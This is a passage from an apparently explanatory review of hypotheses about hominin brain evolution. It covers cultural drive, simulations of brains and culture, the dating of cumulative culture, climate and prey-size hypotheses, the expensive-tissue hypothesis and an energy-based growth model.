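Both Fisher's process and the childcare loop could have increased selection pressure for intelligence, but there is no direct evidence of when either operated in hominins. Fossils do not preserve mating preferences or their genetic covariance with intelligence, and Miller acknowledges that his theory makes very few claims about dates. For childcare, Piantadosi and Kidd cite an argument that *Australopithecus* already bore infants almost as large, relative to the mother's body, as modern humans do. If that is right, large newborns came well before the main evolutionary increase in brain size.

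The fossil record limits what a Fisherian runaway could have done. In the accelerating example above, pressure increases a thousandfold in about 70,000 years, whereas hominin brains grew over two million years at rates that varied about twelvefold. To keep acceleration that low for so long, the upward and downward forces in the example would have had to match to within about 1%. Short bursts that soon reached a limit are more plausible, and the fossils are too sparse to reveal them.

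A threshold helps explain the small brains of *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, which are hard to explain if rivalry alone starts an arms race. Their ancestors may never have had brains large enough, or births early enough, for the childcare loop to begin. But something else must then have caused the initial growth in brain size. If that cause was a richer diet or more useful knowledge to learn, the history of selection pressure depends at least as much on it as on the runaway that followed.

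## Cultural drive

Hominins could also have strengthened selection for intelligence by passing useful skills on to one another, because being good at learning helps more when there are more skills to learn. Selection can then grow stronger even if rivals don't become smarter and mates don't become choosier.

The biochemist Allan Wilson proposed a version of this idea in the 1980s and called it cultural drive. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* recounts his argument that clever animals invent new habits more often and pass them on more effectively. New habits change what natural selection favours, so the population evolves faster. When British birds learned to open milk bottles, for example, those best able to digest the cream could have gained an advantage. Wilson's claim was about the pace of evolution in general.

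The biologist Kevin Laland and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich later developed the idea into an explanation of human brain size. In Laland's version, better social learning preserves more inventions as traditions. More traditions give individuals more to learn, which increases the advantage of a brain that can absorb them. Selection then improves social learning further, and more inventions survive. Henrich emphasises cumulative culture, socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. People who depend on such knowledge need to be good at learning from others, even if they invent little themselves.

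### Copying fidelity

The loop depends on how accurately individuals copy one another. Suppose the inventor of a skill teaches it to one person, who teaches it to another, until somebody fails to learn it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of people who acquire the skill, including the inventor, is 1/(1 − p).

| Copying accuracy | Expected length of chain | Chance of surviving 50 attempts |
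|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 people | almost zero |
| 90% | 10 people | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 people | 8% |
| 99% | 100 people | 61% |

Raising copying accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the failure rate, which doubles the expected length of the chain from 10 people to 20. Raising it from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain only from 2 people to about 2.2. Accurate copying therefore gives people much more time to improve a skill before it disappears.

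Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how a whole collection of skills changes over time. Each simulated group started with two skills. At each of 5,000 steps, it invented a basic skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. The proportion of losses explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how many skills the group had and how complex and useful they were. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification 10%, while the rate of inventing basic skills had no significant effect.

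Culture accumulated only when losses made up no more than about half of the steps. This threshold largely follows from the simulation's design, because every step that is not a loss adds a skill, so the collection grows on average only if losses are in the minority. At a loss rate of 40%, the group gains about 1,000 skills over the run, whereas at 60% it repeatedly loses nearly everything. Loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland varied the rates independently, but they used the loss rate as a stand-in for poor copying. They noted that nobody had measured typical copying fidelity in different species.

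If real cultures have a similar threshold, a small improvement in copying could have greatly increased what there was to learn. Selection pressure could then have risen quickly without any sudden change in the brain.

### A simulation of brains and knowledge

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, including Henrich, simulated the whole loop in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). They hypothesize that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, which animals can acquire by themselves (asocial learning) or from others (social learning).

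The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual inherits a brain size, a tendency to learn socially, a tendency to copy adults other than its parent and an ability to choose knowledgeable teachers. At first, brains are small, and nobody knows anything or learns socially. Every generation then goes through the same stages:

- Learning. The young either learn alone or copy their parent. Those who learn alone acquire, on average, an amount of knowledge proportional to their brain size. Those who copy acquire a fixed fraction of what their teacher knows, with some random variation. Nobody can know more than their brain can hold.
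- Further learning. Individuals can try again alone or copy another adult. This second round represents a longer youth.
- Migration. One individual in ten moves to another group.
- Survival and reproduction. Large brains increase the risk of death, but knowledge reduces it. Survivors who know more have more offspring, and groups with more knowledge can support more members.

The risk of dying before reproducing is

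chance of death = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where b is brain size, a is knowledge and λ is how much knowledge helps survival. An empty brain of size 50 brings a 25% risk. Filling it with knowledge lowers the risk to 9% if λ is 1, and to 3% if λ is 2. But with λ at 1, a full brain of size 60 still brings a risk of 13%, so extra brain tissue reduces survival even when it is full. Larger brains must pay for themselves through additional births or through the growth of knowledgeable groups.

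The birth advantage depends on knowing more than the rest of the group. At the setting that most favoured cumulative culture, someone who knows ten units more than average has about 5% more offspring than an average member, whether the average is 10 or 50. The reward for a given lead in knowledge therefore stays the same as culture grows, but the benefit of brain capacity increases. A large brain gives a social learner little advantage if nobody nearby knows much, but a considerable one if the best teachers know more than a smaller brain could hold.

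Copying usually loses some knowledge, so learners have to choose their teachers well. If they acquire 90% of what a teacher knows, they need to copy someone who knows 11% more than average to reach the average. Occasionally a learner ends up knowing more than the teacher, and if others copy that learner, the improvement spreads.

### Conditions for take-off

Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years. They counted a culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of discovering the group's average level of knowledge alone. Most simulated species never got that far. Four conditions made it more likely:

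- Accurate copying. If everybody began as a social learner, copying had to preserve more than about 85% of a teacher's knowledge. If everybody began as an asocial learner, it had to preserve nearly all of it.
- Capable individual learners. Social learners need somebody to discover things worth copying. But if individuals learn too well alone, they have little reason to copy.
- Limited competition over reproduction. If the most knowledgeable individuals had far more offspring than the rest, large-brained asocial learners took over. Too little variation remained for social learning to spread, and these populations often died out.
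- A rich environment. Knowledge had to improve survival enough to support a costly brain.

The requirement for almost perfect copying is probably too strict, because the researchers deliberately disadvantaged social learners by making them risk missing the second round of learning. Still, *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) also found restrictive conditions. In its model, accurate copying evolves when individual learning is infrequent and carries a fitness penalty, and it is more robust when skills are simple and problems are easy. Such restrictions could explain why many animals learn from one another but very few accumulate knowledge over generations.

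### Comparisons with living primates

The simulation also predicts how traits should correlate across species. Muthukrishna and colleagues treated each outcome as a species and compared the correlations with those reported for primates.

| Correlation | Simulated asocial learners | Simulated social learners | Living primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
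| Brain size and social learning | −0.23 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of youth | −0.53 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The model could explain why brain size and group size correlate in primates but not in hoofed mammals or carnivores, which do less social learning. In a species that learns socially, larger groups contain more knowledge, and that knowledge supports both larger brains and larger groups. Brain size and group size can therefore correlate without either directly causing the other.

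The other rows are less convincing. The simulation's measure of social learning is multiplied by group size, so its correlation with brain size adds almost nothing to the first row. Among primates, the corresponding correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.36 after correcting for shared ancestry. The length of youth is a bigger problem, because it had no clear relationship with either brain size or group size among simulated species with a moderate reliance on social learning, the category in which the researchers place chimpanzees and capuchins.

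In the model, large brains can also evolve through asocial learning, so an increase in a lineage's brain size is not enough to show that culture drove it. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* tests the asocial route in octopuses and their relatives.

### When richer culture favours smaller brains

In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Alexander and Mikhail Markov treated culture as a collection of separate skills, each with its own size and usefulness. Individuals invent skills rarely, learn them from members of their group and sometimes forget them. A larger memory requires a larger brain, and parents need more resources to raise a child with a larger brain.

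As in Gavrilets and Vose's model, little changed until an individual with enough memory acquired a skill worth copying. Brains then grew quickly, but within the 70,000 simulated years they began to shrink, even though the culture as a whole was still becoming more effective.

Two things caused the reversal. Learning takes time, so as memories grew larger, individuals filled them at a later age and had fewer years to benefit. Small skills also spread more easily than large ones, because they fit into the memory an individual has left. Once the culture consisted mostly of small, efficient skills, few individuals lived long enough to fill a large memory, and selection favoured smaller memories.

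Brains became much larger when accurate learning itself required brain tissue and worked equally well for simple and complex skills. Markov and Markov suggest that human language is an ability of this kind. Raising the average lifespan from 27 to 52 years also helped, increasing the number of skills a typical individual knew from about 16 to 36. Tripling the population strengthened the loop as well, but tripling the rate of invention slightly reduced brain size. This fits Lewis and Laland's finding that keeping skills matters more than inventing them from scratch.

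Brain size also depended on the kind of skill. Skills for taking a larger share of the group's food enlarged brains most when groups did not compete with one another, while hunting skills that benefited the whole group enlarged brains only when groups competed strongly. A mixture of the two kinds led to larger brains at every level of competition.

Both simulations show that culture can drive brain growth, although they differ in what helps. In the earlier one, choosing good teachers is important, and knowledge lets groups grow. In the Markovs' simulation, individuals choose teachers at random, and the environment supplies a fixed amount of food. The loop is more credible because it appears in both, but both assume from the start that larger brains hold more useful knowledge. Culture in the Markovs' simulation is also not cumulative, since nobody can improve or combine skills. Its growth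 slows over time, whereas human technology has developed faster and faster.

### When cumulative culture began

If cumulative culture began late, cultural drive would have raised selection pressure for intelligence late. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to find when cumulative culture began by counting the steps needed to make a tool. They examined 62 toolmaking methods from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

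Researchers used the tools of other primates and experiments in making stone tools to estimate how many toolmaking steps hominins could have managed without cumulative culture. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports a baseline of one to six.

| Period | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
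| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Tools were significantly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar date for the earliest evidence of cumulative culture, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Its evidence is late handaxes and tools with stone parts fixed to wooden handles, which are very hard to learn to make by observation alone.

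This is good evidence that cumulative culture existed by 600,000 years ago, but weaker evidence that it was absent before then. Hominins could have learned to make a four-step tool from one another even if a clever individual could have invented it. Experiments with living people may set the baseline too high for a species with a much smaller brain. Knowledge of plants, animals and woodworking also leaves few traces. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions the evidence that technology generally becomes more complex as it accumulates, and an improvement can also make a tool simpler.

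The date also depends on how cumulative culture is defined. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes it both as building on earlier innovations and as producing behaviour that no individual could invent alone. Paige and Perreault test for the second, more demanding definition. A tradition could meet the first long before it met the second.

Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, accepts that hominins depended on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago, but argues that culture and genes were influencing each other well before two million years ago. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old. Handaxes appeared by about 1.75 million years ago and systematically made bone tools by 1.5 million. By about 900,000 years ago, some toolmakers in southern Africa were shaping stones so that they could strike large,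 standardised flakes from them. Lewis and Laland report that many archaeologists credit *Homo erectus* with cumulative culture because of its handaxes, hunting, use of fire and spread beyond Africa.

Hands provide some of the best evidence for an early connection between tools and genes, though selection for better hands is not the same as selection for intelligence. In experiments, people with longer fingers and a stronger precision grip use stone flakes more efficiently. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that stabilises the hand under heavy loads and is otherwise known only from Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Making and using handaxes may have favoured this projection, although Key notes that the projection could instead have made handaxes possible.

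Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make stone tools. An unbroken tradition would explain this, but hominins may instead have reinvented the earliest techniques many times, since untrained people today can work them out for themselves.

How much brain growth the loop could explain depends on when it began. On Gingerich's trend line, more than half of the proportional increase in brain size came after 1.8 million years ago, but only about a fifth came after 600,000 years ago. If the loop began with *Homo erectus*, it could have contributed to most of the growth within *Homo*. If it began 600,000 years ago, something else must explain about four fifths of the whole increase, and culture would have added to the pressure only near the end.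 Arguing against Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the related claim that selection for culture came late.

### Culture as a substitute for brainpower

Culture can also weaken selection for intelligence, because a person who can copy a solution does not need to be clever enough to find it. In the invented example below, each useful technique adds 1% to the number of offspring that a person with none would have.

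| Situation | Techniques an average person knows | Techniques a clever person knows | Clever person's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody learns alone | 2 | 3 | 1% |
| Everybody can copy, and 3 techniques exist | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Everybody can copy, and 100 techniques exist | 50 | 60 | 7% |

Copying first removes the advantage of being clever, then restores and increases it once there is more to learn than anyone can master. In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, brains shrank as social learners replaced asocial ones, because social learners could acquire knowledge without discovering it themselves. Brains grew again once most of the population learned socially.

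The advantage can shrink again if a culture becomes easier to use. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that copying became more accurate first through genetic changes, including those behind language, and later through cultural ones such as teaching and simpler procedures. Specialisation has a similar effect, since a potter and a toolmaker who trade with each other need to learn only one craft each. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect such changes to let knowledge keep growing after difficult births and other drawbacks of large brains have stopped brains from evolving to be larger.

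The stable brain size that Villmoare and Grabowski found in *Homo sapiens* fits this account, since technology changed enormously over the same period. But brain size could have stayed the same because the drawbacks of further growth had become too great, even if people still gained from better memory or language.

Substitution is therefore a good objection to the idea that cultural drive steadily increased the pressure for intelligence. It suggests that the pressure could have fallen when copying first became common, risen as knowledge accumulated, and fallen again when teaching and specialisation made that knowledge easier to use, so it does not support the idea of constant pressure either.

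### Whether large brains came first

Large brains may have evolved mostly for reasons other than cumulative culture and then made it possible. *Homo heidelbergensis* already had a large brain when it appeared about 600,000 years ago. Muthukrishna and colleagues accept that rivalry, the demands of group life or individual learning may have enlarged hominin brains before culture began to accumulate. Their model even requires individuals who can already learn well on their own.

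This would limit what culture explains, but it would not rule out a feedback loop. Brains could have grown for other reasons until copying became accurate enough for culture to help drive further growth. Gingerich's last phase of brain growth began close to Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture, but the date it began is too uncertain to show which came first.

Studies of living toolmakers have a similar difficulty. Key describes research in which people with stronger connections beneath part of the left frontal lobe were better at making handaxes. If such differences are heritable, toolmaking could have favoured people with those connections. But training in toolmaking changed the connections between the frontal and parietal lobes, so some of the differences between people may result from practice.

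*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* argues that researchers can investigate what caused hominin brains to grow by reproducing that growth in a model and then changing one factor at a time. The model must predict actual brain sizes, since a factor that favours larger brains might still produce brains much smaller or larger than ours. The two cultural simulations measure brain size in arbitrary units, so they cannot show how much of the growth in hominin brains was due to culture.

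## Ecological hypotheses and the falling cost of a large brain

In the social, sexual and cultural hypotheses, the pressure for intelligence comes from other hominins. In ecological hypotheses, it comes from the difficulty of finding food and surviving changes in climate. A drought does not become harder to survive as hominins become cleverer, so most of these hypotheses give no reason for the pressure to keep rising. The environment also affects how easily an animal can feed a large brain. If feeding one becomes easier, brains can grow even if intelligence is no more useful than before.

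### Food, climate and prey

| Source of pressure | Expected history of the pressure |
|---|---|
| Food that is hard to extract | Strong after a change of diet, then fading |
| Variable climate | Rising as swings in climate widen |
| East African lakes | Pulses |
| Declining prey size | Rising as large animals disappear |

According to the extractive foraging hypothesis, which Parker and Gibson proposed in 1979, primates need larger brains if they rely on nutritious foods that are hidden, such as nuts in shells, roots underground and marrow in bones. But roots do not get harder to dig up over time, so in moving-optimum terms the best brain size shifts once, when the diet changes, and the pressure fades as brains approach it. With the earlier example values (a w of 20 and a V of 0.5), the gap between actual and best brain size halves about every 27 generations, or 700 years. Even if selection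 were a hundred times weaker, the gap would halve in about 70,000 years. One change of diet therefore cannot explain two million years of growth, although a series of changes could. *Through Time and Across Traits* makes the general point that a problem of fixed size cannot explain continued change.

The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts proposed that hominins adapted to the unpredictability of their environment instead of to any one habitat. As wet and dry periods alternated, species that depended on one set of conditions died out and flexible ones survived. Selection pressure should then have risen as climate swings widened. However, a typical wet-dry cycle in East Africa lasted about 23,000 years, or over 900 generations, so no individual lived through one. Intelligence must have helped either during rapid transitions or by saving whole populations from extinction. If it saved populations,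 average brain size could rise even if clever individuals had no more children than their neighbours.

The pulsed climate variability hypothesis focuses on shorter episodes when deep lakes along the East African Rift repeatedly filled and dried up. Full lakes brought plenty of food but left less land to live on, and severe shortages followed when they dried up. Selection would have been strong during these episodes and weaker in between.

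The prey-size hypothesis predicts the steadiest rise in selection pressure for intelligence. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2021) argue in *Prey Size Decline as a Unifying Ecological Selecting Agent* that *Homo erectus* specialised in hunting very large animals, and that later hominins had to adapt as these became scarce. Elephants tend to stand their ground, so hunters can trap them in mud and kill them with thrusting spears. Smaller animals run away and leave fainter tracks. They also contain less fat, which matters because people can get only about 35–50% of their calories from protein. Hunting small animals yields a fifth to a half as many calories per hour as hunting medium-sized ones. A hunter who can guess where an animal has gone saves the energy of following every footprint. If more intelligent hunters also killed off more of the large animals, they would have increased the selection pressure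 for intelligence.

The timing roughly fits the hypothesis. The number of African plant-eating species weighing between 80 and 1,000 kg began to decline about a million years ago, and the brain grew fastest relative to the body between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago. But the hypothesis is mainly about growth after *Homo erectus*, not the rapid increase that began two million years ago. Neanderthals are also hard to explain, since they had large brains but still hunted large game. Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest that Neanderthal brains were organised differently. Smaller prey would also have made a large brain harder to feed, so the net selection pressure may not have risen even if intelligence became more useful.

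Ben-Dor and Barkai describe their support as preliminary. A regional comparison would be a better test. Their *Declining Prey Size in the Southern African Pleistocene* analyses prey sizes from 184 contexts at 49 archaeological sites, but a test would also need enough well-dated skulls from the same region.

### East African lakes and brain size

*Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (Shultz and Maslin, 2013) tested the lake hypothesis. The study used published geological data to calculate the fraction of seven rift basins that contained lakes in each 50,000-year interval. It then combined this fraction with other climate records, such as desert dust in marine sediments, to predict hominin brain size.

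The largest increase in brain size fits the hypothesis. By about 1.9 million years ago, early African *Homo erectus* had a brain more than 80% larger than that of *Australopithecus afarensis*. At that time at least five of the seven basins contained lakes, which happened in only one other period.

But this is a single coincidence, and its date is uncertain. Maslin, Shultz and Trauth (2015), in *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution*, note a lack of brain-size data between 2.5 and 2.0 million years ago, so the increase could have begun before the lakes formed. By their dates, lake phases cover about a third of the last three million years. A rapid increase in brain size at a random date would therefore have about a one in three chance of falling within a lake phase, and a smaller chance of coinciding with one of the two largest. Brain size also changed little between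 4.0 and 2.5 million years ago, despite four lake phases in that period.

After the initial jump, the relationship reversed. Shultz and Maslin found that, controlling for genus and date, African hominins had larger brains when there were fewer lakes (coefficient −0.21, standard error 0.06). In Asia the coefficient was slightly positive (0.04, standard error 0.02). They suggest that wet periods pushed larger-brained hominins out of Africa into Eurasia.

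In Shultz and Maslin's account, lakes favoured larger brains around 1.9 million years ago, and dry conditions favoured them later. Both could be true, but an explanation that allows either would fit almost any sequence of climates. They describe climate's connection with brain size as "less clear" than its connection with the appearance and spread of new species, and they accept that competition among hominins may also have played a significant role.

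### Why trends correlate

Shultz and Maslin included date in their analysis to guard against the correlation that even unrelated trends produce, which can be high. Suppose brain size and the amount of dust in marine sediments both rise in a straight line, each with random scatter half as large as the spread produced by its trend. The expected correlation is

1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

Subtracting a straight trend from each series solves the problem only if the real trends are straight. Brain size grew faster at some times than at others, so some bends would remain after the subtraction and could match bends in a climate record by chance. The number of skulls also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Skulls from the same lake phase share a climate, so the roughly 50 African skulls in the analysis represent only a handful of wet and dry periods.

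As with group size, the direction of cause is uncertain, because larger brains could have enabled hominins to live in more variable environments, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note. Evidence from living primates is mixed. *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* reports that one study linked innovation in primates to variable climates, but that a replication with more species did not confirm the link.

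### Local climates in the last million years

Shared trends are less of a problem when comparing hominins who lived in different places. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) used a climate model to estimate conditions at the place and date of each fossil. They had 166 brain sizes and 204 body sizes from the last million years, which they grouped into Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and earlier Middle Pleistocene *Homo*.

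Differences between the three groups explained 47% of the variation in brain size. The variability of rainfall over 10,000-year periods explained only about another 5%. Contrary to Potts's hypothesis, brains were 2.7% smaller for each unit of variability on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier Middle Pleistocene group alone, brains were also about 2% smaller for every extra 100 grams of carbon that plants fixed per square metre. Will and colleagues suggest that less productive grasslands supported more large animals, and that hunting them favoured larger brains.

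Neither result is secure. Will and colleagues tested ten climate variables and required each to improve the model's score by at least two points. If the variables were independent and had no effect on brain size, at least one would still pass in a single dataset about 37% of the time. The rainfall model was the best in 70% of their resampled datasets.

Using the same method, the researchers found a clear effect of climate on body size. Bodies were 0.87% heavier for each degree of cooling, and average temperature explained about 15% of the variation in body size. The researchers had enough data to detect a moderate effect of temperature on brain size but found none, which is fairly good evidence that cold did not drive brain growth within these groups.

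It is much weaker evidence against Potts's hypothesis. The analysis had little power to detect effects of long-term variability, and it does not cover the period before a million years ago, which is the main focus of the original hypothesis. If climate helped determine which species evolved, its effect would also be hidden in the differences between groups. A model that follows growth within each species could help, and Püschel and colleagues propose adding climate to theirs.

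Food shortages may make a large brain dangerous to maintain, which would explain smaller brains in places with unreliable rainfall. In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik report that, similarly, living primate species whose energy intake varies more between seasons have smaller brains for their body size. Intelligence can help an animal find food in a bad season, but its brain still needs energy when food runs short.

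### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

Brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy per kilogram as resting muscle. Yet people use about as much energy at rest as an average mammal of the same weight. In 1995 the anthropologist Leslie Aiello and the physiologist Peter Wheeler proposed that hominins offset the energy used by a larger brain with the energy saved by a smaller gut.

Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, gives the figures for a 65 kg person. The brain is about 850 g heavier than expected for a primate of that weight, and the gut is 781 g lighter. Multiplying each by the energy that a kilogram of the tissue uses gives

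extra brain: 0.850 kg × 11.2 watts per kg = 9.5 watts

missing gut: 0.781 kg × 12.2 watts per kg = 9.5 watts

Other organs have less room to shrink. A body of a given size needs a heart and kidneys of a certain size, and the liver has to store glucose for the brain. Saving the same energy on muscle would mean replacing 19 kg of it, or 70% of the total, with tissue that used no energy.

A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, such as meat, oily seeds and sugary fruit. The narrow ribcage and pelvis of a *Homo erectus* skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya suggest that the species already had a smaller gut than *Australopithecus*. Aiello therefore calls a better diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth. It gave the body enough energy to support a large brain, but something else, which she calls a "prime mover", may have made a large brain useful. She adds that getting better food may itself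 have required more intelligence, so diet could have been both releaser and mover.

### How brains can grow when intelligence is no more useful

In an invented example, a 1% larger brain always brings 0.09% more offspring through better decisions. That 1% is 4.5 ml for a 450 ml brain and 13.5 ml for a 1,350 ml brain, so each extra millilitre adds fewer offspring in a larger brain. Brain size stops increasing when the offspring gained from another millilitre equal the offspring lost by feeding it.

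| Offspring lost per extra 100 ml | Brain size at which growth stops |
|---|---|
| 2% | 450 ml |
| 1% | 900 ml |
| 0.67% | 1,350 ml |

The brain triples in size as its cost falls by two thirds, but the advantage of a 1% larger brain stays the same throughout. Its cost in offspring can fall without the tissue using less energy if food becomes easier to get. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* uses the same logic, pointing out that selection would not favour even a useful increase in brain size if it made starvation too likely.

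If the cost of a large brain fell in a few large steps, brains would grow in bursts, whereas a gradual fall could let them grow steadily for as long as it continued. Anyone who wrongly assumed that the cost was constant could mistake either pattern for a rise in the benefit of intelligence.

### Evidence against the gut trade-off

Aiello and Wheeler supported their hypothesis with data from 18 primate species, in which relative brain size and relative gut size correlated at −0.69. In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested the hypothesis on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They compared organ sizes with body mass excluding fat, because fat can make a normal brain look small for an animal's weight. They found no negative correlation between brain size and the size of the gut or any other expensive organ.

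This is strong evidence against the trade-off as a general rule in mammals. However, Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports that the measurements came from 191 specimens, fewer than two per species on average, which could have hidden a weak relationship. Some fish do show the trade-off. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that larger-brained cichlids in Lake Tanganyika have smaller guts. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, studied guppies in which breeding for larger brains had produced smaller guts. Isler and van Schaik conclude that the trade-off could still have played a part in human evolution, but that testing this would require better data on the bodies of great apes.

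The puzzle the hypothesis was meant to solve may also be smaller than it appeared. Isler and van Schaik recalculated the resting energy use of chimpanzees from measurements made in the 1930s. By this estimate, people with the same fat-free body mass use roughly 150 to 250 kilocalories more per day at rest than chimpanzees do. The extra brain tissue, which Aiello put at 850 g, uses about 200 kilocalories per day, so a higher metabolism could have supplied this energy without any reduction in the gut. The estimate is uncertain because most of the chimpanzees were infants and only five were over ten years old.

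### Other ways to afford a large brain

Isler and van Schaik's expensive brain framework includes the gut as only one possible source of savings. An animal can also take in more energy, or spend less on movement, growth and reproduction. They think that most primates would benefit from being cleverer, so the species with large brains are mainly those that can afford them. They give these dates for changes that could have made brains more affordable in hominins:

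| Change | Effect | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools and meat from large animals | Richer and more reliable diet | 2.6 to 2.5 million years ago |
| Efficient walking | Less energy spent on movement | 1.8 million years ago |
| Care for the sick and injured | Lower mortality | 1.8 million years ago |
| Use of fire for cooking | Food that is easier to digest | 1 million years ago |

Help with childcare may have been especially important. Large-brained mammals reproduce slowly, and beyond a certain brain size a population recovers too slowly from disasters to survive for long. Isler and van Schaik call this limit the "gray ceiling" and put it at roughly 600–700 ml for apes whose mothers raise their young alone. If others help feed mothers and children, females can have offspring more often, and the limit rises. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* both had brains below the limit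 for mothers without help. They may have lacked this help, although there is no direct evidence either way.

The dates fit meat eating and stone tools better than cooking. Both appeared before the rapid brain growth that began about two million years ago, whereas cooking seems to have come too late to start it, unless older fires left no trace. Ben-Dor and Barkai note that evidence for regular use of fire becomes much more common only after 400,000 years ago, when *Homo heidelbergensis* already had a large brain. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* rejects any connection between cooking and brain growth. According to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains*, Isler thinks that energy savings accumulated over two million years rather than in one short period.

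### Whether ecological selection intensified

Ecological hypotheses allow for rising selection pressure for intelligence but do not require it. The prey-size hypothesis implies a rise, as does Potts's hypothesis if climate swings kept widening. A new food, a lake phase or an energy saving would instead produce a burst of brain growth that ends once brains have adjusted. Aiello inferred such a burst from an older set of fossils, in which brain size changed little between early African *Homo erectus* and about 500,000 years ago. She concluded that the factors favouring larger brains around two million years ago were specific to that period.

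Gingerich's pattern of alternating growth and pauses is more consistent with such bursts than with a steady rise, but it does not show what caused them. His first phase of growth began with the lake phase of 2.0 to 1.7 million years ago. The second began about 700,000 years ago, and most of it fell in the long gap between the lake phase of 1.1 to 0.9 million years ago and the one 200,000 years ago. If pulses of selection or energy savings caused both phases of growth, the pulses were probably not all of the same kind.

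As large brains became easier to feed, rivalry, mate choice or culture could also have had a stronger effect on brain size, because an unchanged social advantage can then be enough to make the brain grow. Separating these causes requires a model that weighs the benefits of intelligence against the energy a brain uses. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, ecological challenges account for the largest share of human brain growth.

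## A growth model that compares the causes, and brain size as a by-product

González-Forero and Gardner could compare ecological and social causes because their 2018 model expresses both in terms of energy. It calculates how large a female's brain and body become if she divides her energy in the way that leaves the most offspring. It gives both sizes in kilograms, so researchers can compare them with real brains and bodies. A later version of the model led to the claim that the human brain tripled in size without any direct selection for larger brains.

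### Energy, skills and four kinds of challenge

The model divides the body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else, called somatic tissue. A larger body has a larger energy budget, but all tissue needs energy for upkeep, and a kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much as a kilogram of somatic tissue. The energy left over pays for growth:

growth of a tissue = its share of the spare energy × spare energy / energy needed to build a kilogram

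These shares are the traits that evolve, and they can differ at every age. A girl who puts more energy into her brain has less for the rest of her body and for early reproduction, but she learns more. Half of the brain's energy goes to learning and remembering skills for getting food. The more she knows, the more of this energy she needs for remembering, and learning stops when remembering takes all of it. Adult skill is therefore proportional to adult brain size. A 1.3 kg brain ends up with about 4 terabytes of these skills, while one rough estimate puts the storage capacity of the human neocortex at 600 terabytes.

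Skills pay for themselves by increasing the energy budget. At any moment, a female faces some challenge that yields energy if she succeeds:

chance of success = c / (c + d)

Here c is her competence, which rises with skill, and d is the difficulty. There are four kinds of challenge:

- Ecological. She works alone, for example to find or process food, and the environment sets the difficulty.
- Cooperative. She and a partner of the same age combine their skills against the same fixed difficulty.
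- Competition between individuals. The difficulty is the competence of a rival of the same age.
- Competition between groups. She and a partner face two rivals, whose combined competence is the difficulty.

The results depend heavily on how quickly the returns to learning diminish. They diminish weakly in the version of the model where competence is e^(0.6 × skill), and strongly in the version where it is skill^0.6. The table applies both formulas to an ecological challenge with a difficulty of 1.15, the value used for *Homo sapiens*. It excludes the food that young females get from their mothers.

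| Terabyte learnt since birth | Added chance of success, weakly diminishing | Added chance of success, strongly diminishing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 points | 10 points |
| Second | 13 points | 6 points |
| Third | 10 points | 4 points |
| Fourth | 7 points | 3 points |

### Why social challenges do not produce a human brain

With weakly diminishing returns, 4 terabytes of skill raise the chance of success at an ecological challenge from 47% to 91%. In a contest between individuals, someone with 4 terabytes beats a rival with 3 about 65% of the time. But once the rival also has 4, each wins half the time, as they did when neither had any skill. Both now have brains that need a lot of energy, but they get no more food than before.

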